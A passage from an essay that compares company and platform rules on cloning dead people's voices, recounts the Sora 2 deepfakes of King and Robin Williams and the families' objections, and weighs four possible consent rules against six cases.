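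ElevenLabs' first licences for dead actors were narrower. In 2024 the estates of Garland, Laurence Olivier, James Dean and Burt Reynolds licensed the actors' voices for an app that reads articles and books aloud, and ElevenLabs kept those voices out of its general library, according to Domus' *New AI raises the voices of famous dead actors from the dead* (2024). Garland's and Olivier's voices are now also in the marketplace, where businesses can ask to use them in commercials. The estates can still refuse these requests, but neither actor had any say in the change.

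Under ElevenLabs' rules, Garland's estate can approve an advertisement in her voice, but a widow can't use the company's best cloning tool to hear her husband read a story. ElevenLabs can check the rights of a few dozen estates much more easily than the family circumstances of everyone who uploads a voicemail, but its rules are still strictest for private use, which affects the fewest people.

OpenAI's check is tougher. Only eligible customers can clone a voice, and they must submit a sample of it and a recording of the same person reading a set sentence. In the English version, the speaker begins "I am the owner of this voice" and agrees to the creation of a synthetic voice model. The request fails if the speaker departs from the script or the two voices don't match. OpenAI will therefore clone a dead person's voice only if that person recorded the sentence before dying. The sentence doesn't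 limit what the cloned voice may later say.

OpenAI's general rules are looser. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using someone's likeness or voice without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They don't mention the dead. On a plain reading, a clearly labelled clip wouldn't break this rule, because nobody would be confused, although separate rules against harassment and political campaigning might still apply.

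Other providers also require consent from the speaker. Microsoft requires a recorded statement of consent for every professional voice. Until September 2026, Speechify accepted a name and an email address as evidence of consent, but its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that customers now have to complete a check proving that the speaker agreed. These checks make sense for protecting living people from fraud, but they also prevent customers from cloning the voices of most dead people, probably as a side effect.

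### Platforms

People normally have to file their own complaints about synthetic copies of themselves on YouTube, but its *Privacy Guidelines* let a close family member complain on behalf of someone who has died. YouTube then considers whether the clip is realistic, whether the person is identifiable, whether it is parody or otherwise in the public interest, and whether it shows a public figure committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate. It also considers whether the uploader disclosed that the clip was synthetic, but a label doesn't necessarily prevent removal, as The Decoder's *YouTube cracks down on AI deepfakes with new privacy removal process* points out.

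YouTube applies these rules worldwide, even where the clip is legal. The union leader's daughter could complain to YouTube about a labelled clone even if British law gave her no claim. YouTube makes the final decision, and it might reject her complaint because a clip about a strike has some public interest. The pacifist in the recruiting video left no family, so no relative could complain for him.

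Meta, TikTok and Spotify differ on whether a label is enough. Meta announced in April 2024 that it would generally label AI-generated media instead of removing it, unless the content broke another rule. TikTok introduced a switch that lets creators declare AI content. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024), produced for the non-profit Partnership on AI, includes the switch among its eleven cases. TikTok's 2023 rules also banned synthetic media showing real private individuals. In September 2025 Spotify announced that it would allow vocal impersonation in music only if the impersonated artist had authorised it. For a dead singer, the estate would presumably have to authorise it.

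The table compares the ElevenLabs, OpenAI and YouTube rules.

| Service | Consent required | Check | Is a label enough? | Who can ask for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs professional clone | The speaker's own | The speaker verifies the voice | No | The person whose voice it is; anyone can report a breach of the company's policy |
| ElevenLabs instant clone | The speaker's own | Identity verification | No | The same |
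| ElevenLabs marketplace | The person's or the estate's | Verified rights holders approve each project | No | Depends on the licence |
| OpenAI voice cloning | The speaker's own | Spoken consent that matches the sample | No | No stated procedure for relatives |
| YouTube | None before upload | Review after a complaint | No, but it counts in the uploader's favour | A close relative of the dead person |

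ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) has a form for people who believe someone has used "your voice" without consent. The company could easily add a version for relatives of dead people.

### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, an app that generated realistic ten-second videos with sound, on 30 September 2025. Living people had to record themselves before anyone could use their faces and voices in a video, and they could decide who was allowed to do so. But users could recreate the faces and voices of dead celebrities and historical figures without asking anyone's permission.

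Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reports that within three weeks of Sora's launch, AI-generated videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing from the police had spread across social media. Another video showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech, and one showed John F. Kennedy joking about the killing of the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk.

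Robin Williams's daughter, Zelda, asked the public to stop sending her "AI videos of Dad" and added, "it's NOT what he'd want". Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice wrote, "Please stop." Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reports that George Carlin's daughter, Kelly Carlin-McCall, was getting emails every day about AI videos of her father and found it "overwhelming, and depressing".

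OpenAI had put a visible watermark on Sora's videos from the start, and these relatives knew that the videos were fake. Their complaints are therefore good evidence against the fourth premise, that misleading the audience is the only wrong involved. Williams objected that strangers were "puppeteering" people like her father, and philosophers have made much the same objection to simulations of the dead.

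OpenAI first told Axios that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that the estates of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to block their likeness. It didn't define "recently", but Martin Luther King Jr., who had been dead for 57 years, was unlikely to qualify. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced a pause on videos of him. No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints* prints the statement, in which OpenAI accepted that "public figures and their families should ultimately have control" and let any estate opt out, not only those of the recently deceased.

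The law firm Mishcon de Reya called the opt-out "deeply flawed" because families had to act first and clips that had already spread stayed in circulation. Its *Deepfakes of the deceased* (2025) also mentions that the firm had successfully used the procedure for the families of prominent people. An opt-out can evidently work for families who know about it and can pay a lawyer. No Film School pointed out that it was unclear what protected dead public figures without representatives.

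The pause was also too broad. It covered all videos of King, so it would have stopped a history teacher's respectful reconstruction along with the racist clips. Bernice King thought that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and were just "foolish", according to The Source's *OpenAI Pulls Plug On MLK Jr. Deepfakes After Request From King Family*. But foolishness is a poor test, because much satire is foolish.

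The stricter rule for the living didn't always work either. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who hadn't opted in. OpenAI, Cranston and the actors' union then issued a joint statement promising better protection.

OpenAI discontinued Sora because it wanted to narrow its focus and the app used a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), not because of these complaints. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April 2026 as the closing date for the app and website, and 24 September for the version other companies could build on. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*, reports that the company also dropped its plans for video generation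 in ChatGPT. The estates' opt-out applied to Sora, so it ended with the product, and OpenAI's current usage policies contain no replacement.

In September 2026, nearly five months after the app closed, another fake clip of Robin Williams spread online, a supposed private recording from 2013 in which he appeared to talk about conspiracies. Tech Times UK's *Robin Williams' Daughter Slams Late Actor's AI Video* (2026) quotes Zelda Williams's reply that the voice was "robotic and terrible" and that anyone who believed it must have watched his films on mute. She told its maker: "Just because he's gone does not mean he's now your puppet." A label would have dealt with the deception, but the maker was presenting the clip as genuine and had no reason to add one.

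### Four possible rules

A company setting a policy on dead people's voices could require only a label, require a label and the estate's permission, accept only voices whose owners authorised this before death, or set different requirements for different uses.

The best argument for a **label-only** rule is that nobody has to decide who speaks for the dead. A company can apply the rule equally to Thomas Edison and to someone who died last week, and satirists and historians don't need permission from the families of the people they write about. The rule also gives people little reason to avoid the mainstream services that mark their output. Its main drawback is that a label does not address the complaints of people like Zelda Williams. Labels also don't work for many listeners, even on the platforms that apply them most often.

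If the rule requires both a label and the estate's permission, a company knows whom to ask, and producers can still use the voices of people who died before cloning existed. Heirs often knew the person and can refuse uses that a moderator wouldn't recognise as hurtful. But they can also block worthwhile uses and approve bad ones. A nephew could refuse a historian who found something embarrassing in his uncle's letters, then license the same voice to a casino.

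This rule is also harsh when there is no estate. Nobody could give permission for the pacifist's voice, so neither the army nor his old peace movement could use it. Under OpenAI's opt-out, by contrast, anybody could use a voice until an estate objected, and a person without heirs had nobody to object.

Requiring **authorisation before death** is the only rule that makes the dead person's own decision a condition of every use. It is fairly easy to check, since a provider can ask people to record their consent while they are alive, as OpenAI does. It also fits the survey about Catherine, where her own agreement counted for much more than her parents'.

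But the rule would also prohibit synthetic voices of nearly everyone who has died so far. Leibowicz and Cardona describe how the video company D-ID obtained consent to recreate victims of domestic violence for a campaign. The consent presumably came from their families, because hardly anyone plans for such a use of their voice. A strict rule would forbid the campaign even if the families wanted it.

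A company could set stricter conditions the further a use is from the dead person's own purposes. One version would let close relatives make a private clone unless the person had refused. Documentaries that voice someone's real words would need a caption identifying who wrote them. Satire, criticism and history would need a label but nobody's permission. A new acting role would need the estate's agreement and no good evidence that the actor would have objected. Advertising and political campaigning would need the person's own consent, and companies could never advertise to mourners in the voice of the person they had lost.

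Setting different requirements for different uses fits the objections better than a single requirement, because people object to different things in a game show and a family archive. But somebody has to classify each use, and uploaders have an incentive to call everything satire. Moderators will disagree, particularly about clips in languages or traditions they don't know well. Leibowicz and Cardona recommend that companies publish their decisions on borderline cases so that others can learn from them, but doubt that voluntary commitments will be enough to get companies to do so.

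Open models limit what any of the four can achieve, because people can run them without a provider's approval. Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, has proposed a "voice consent gate", software that clones a voice only after someone has read a newly generated sentence aloud. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) recommends recording the sentence live through a microphone, so that nobody can upload an old recording. The company acknowledges that another cloning system could produce the sentence. Someone could therefore use an existing clone of a dead person's voice to pass the check and make another clone.

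Anyone running the code could also remove the gate. It may still deter casual users, who are probably the majority, but a strict rule on a commercial platform can push others to open models. If ElevenLabs turns away a widow and her son clones his father's voice with an open model, the result may carry no watermark. If the clip then spreads beyond the family, strangers will find it harder to identify as synthetic than if the company had helped her.

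### Six cases

The table applies the rules to six cases. All the clips have labels, and only the dying man left instructions, which cover private use by his family.

| Case | Label only | Label plus estate permission | Authorised before death | Varies with the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dying man records his voice for his family | Allowed | Allowed if the estate agrees | Allowed | Allowed |
| A widow makes a private clone from voicemails | Allowed | Allowed if the estate agrees | Forbidden | Allowed |
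| A documentary voices a dead writer's real letters | Allowed | Allowed if the estate agrees | Forbidden | Allowed with a caption identifying the writer |
| An estate licenses a dead actor's voice for a new role | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed unless the actor would probably have objected |
| A stranger's labelled clip of a dead singer goes viral | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed only as satire, criticism or history |
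| A griefbot advertises insurance to a woman in her dead mother's voice | Allowed | Allowed if the estate agrees | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The label-only rule allows everything in the table, and requiring consent before death allows only the dying man's recording. Most of the disagreement is therefore about cases where the dead person never decided whether their voice could be used, which is the usual situation.

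The estate rule can fail even in the dying man's case. If his brother controls the estate, the brother could stop the family from using the voice the man made for them. A sensible company would let the man's own instructions override the estate, whether the brother wanted to block the family's use of the voice or license it to an advertiser.

An estate veto seems hardest to justify for the widow's private clone. If her husband's children from an earlier marriage controlled his estate, they would have a say in what she listens to at home. Requiring his prior consent is easier to defend, because many people dislike the idea of anyone recreating them. But a private clone imposes much less on him than a public one, and there is no audience to protect. Asking her to declare that he never refused, and keeping the clone private, would be a reasonable compromise.

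For the documentary, the value of requiring the estate's permission depends on why the family might refuse. If they think the letters are too private, they are objecting to publication, which they may already be able to prevent if they own the copyright. If they dislike the film's argument, a veto would let them interfere with how history is told. Banning the clone altogether would do limited harm, because the producer could hire an actor to read the letters, as Ken Burns did for Lincoln's.

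A good caption would make a cloned voice acceptable in most documentaries. A BBC film about Alcoholics Anonymous used AI to disguise people's faces. The narrator mentioned this at the start, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. A film could do the same with a cloned voice and also say who wrote the words.

Labels are harder to fit into a drama. Respeecher, which clones voices for film studios, told Partnership on AI that film-makers worry about labels disrupting the story. Leibowicz and Cardona recommend labelling creative work anyway, but with more care for how the label affects the work. Netflix's opening text about Gene Wilder is one way to do this. It is less clear whether his estate's permission should have been enough. Under the estate rule, it is. Under the use-based rule, reviewers would also consider his dislike of remakes, and two reviewers could easily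 disagree about how much weight to give that.

The conflict is sharpest when a stranger makes a viral clip. A clip in which a dead singer comforts his parents, like the one of Qiao Renliang, isn't satire or information about his life, so very little is lost by removing it when the parents object. A sketch mocking the singer's politics should stay up, even if it upsets his parents just as much. Platforms could base the decision on whether the clip comments on the dead person. If it does, a label would be enough, but if it only uses the voice to get attention, the family's objection should normally prevail. This can be hard to judge. A user might call the grocery-store clip of King a joke about his reputation when most viewers would see a racist stereotype.

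The label-only and estate rules both fail to stop the company in the griefbot advertisement from exploiting the daughter's attachment to her mother. Her brother could even have sold the estate's permission. Her mother's prior consent wouldn't solve the problem either, because the mother can't consent to this exploitation on her daughter's behalf. A public advertisement in John Wayne's voice is different because most listeners never knew him, and his own wishes are the main concern.

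### Who could apply which rule

The rules that vary by use give the most defensible results in these cases, but a company would struggle to apply all of them when someone uploads a voicemail. Companies could divide that work according to what each can see.

Providers can best check permission because they have the recordings and the customer's details. For a private clone, ElevenLabs could accept a death certificate and evidence of a close relationship, then restrict the clone to the customer's account and keep it watermarked. Before offering a voice for commercials on its marketplace, the company could ask the estate for evidence that the dead person had agreed to advertising. Most voices in the current catalogue would probably not qualify, so the company and the estates would lose money, but those voices could remain available for audiobooks and documentaries.

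Some providers can also examine what customers make. Leibowicz and Cardona describe how the video company Synthesia moderates content as customers create it, before it reaches a social network. A voice-cloning service could likewise refuse a script for a political endorsement in a dead person's voice.

Platforms are better placed to judge the finished clip and its audience. YouTube's list of factors already covers much of what a use-based rule needs, but it should also include whether the disclosure identifies who wrote the words. YouTube could also act on evidence from people outside the family. If a historian can show that the schoolteacher campaigned against war for forty years, a moderator shouldn't need a relative's complaint before acting on the army's video.
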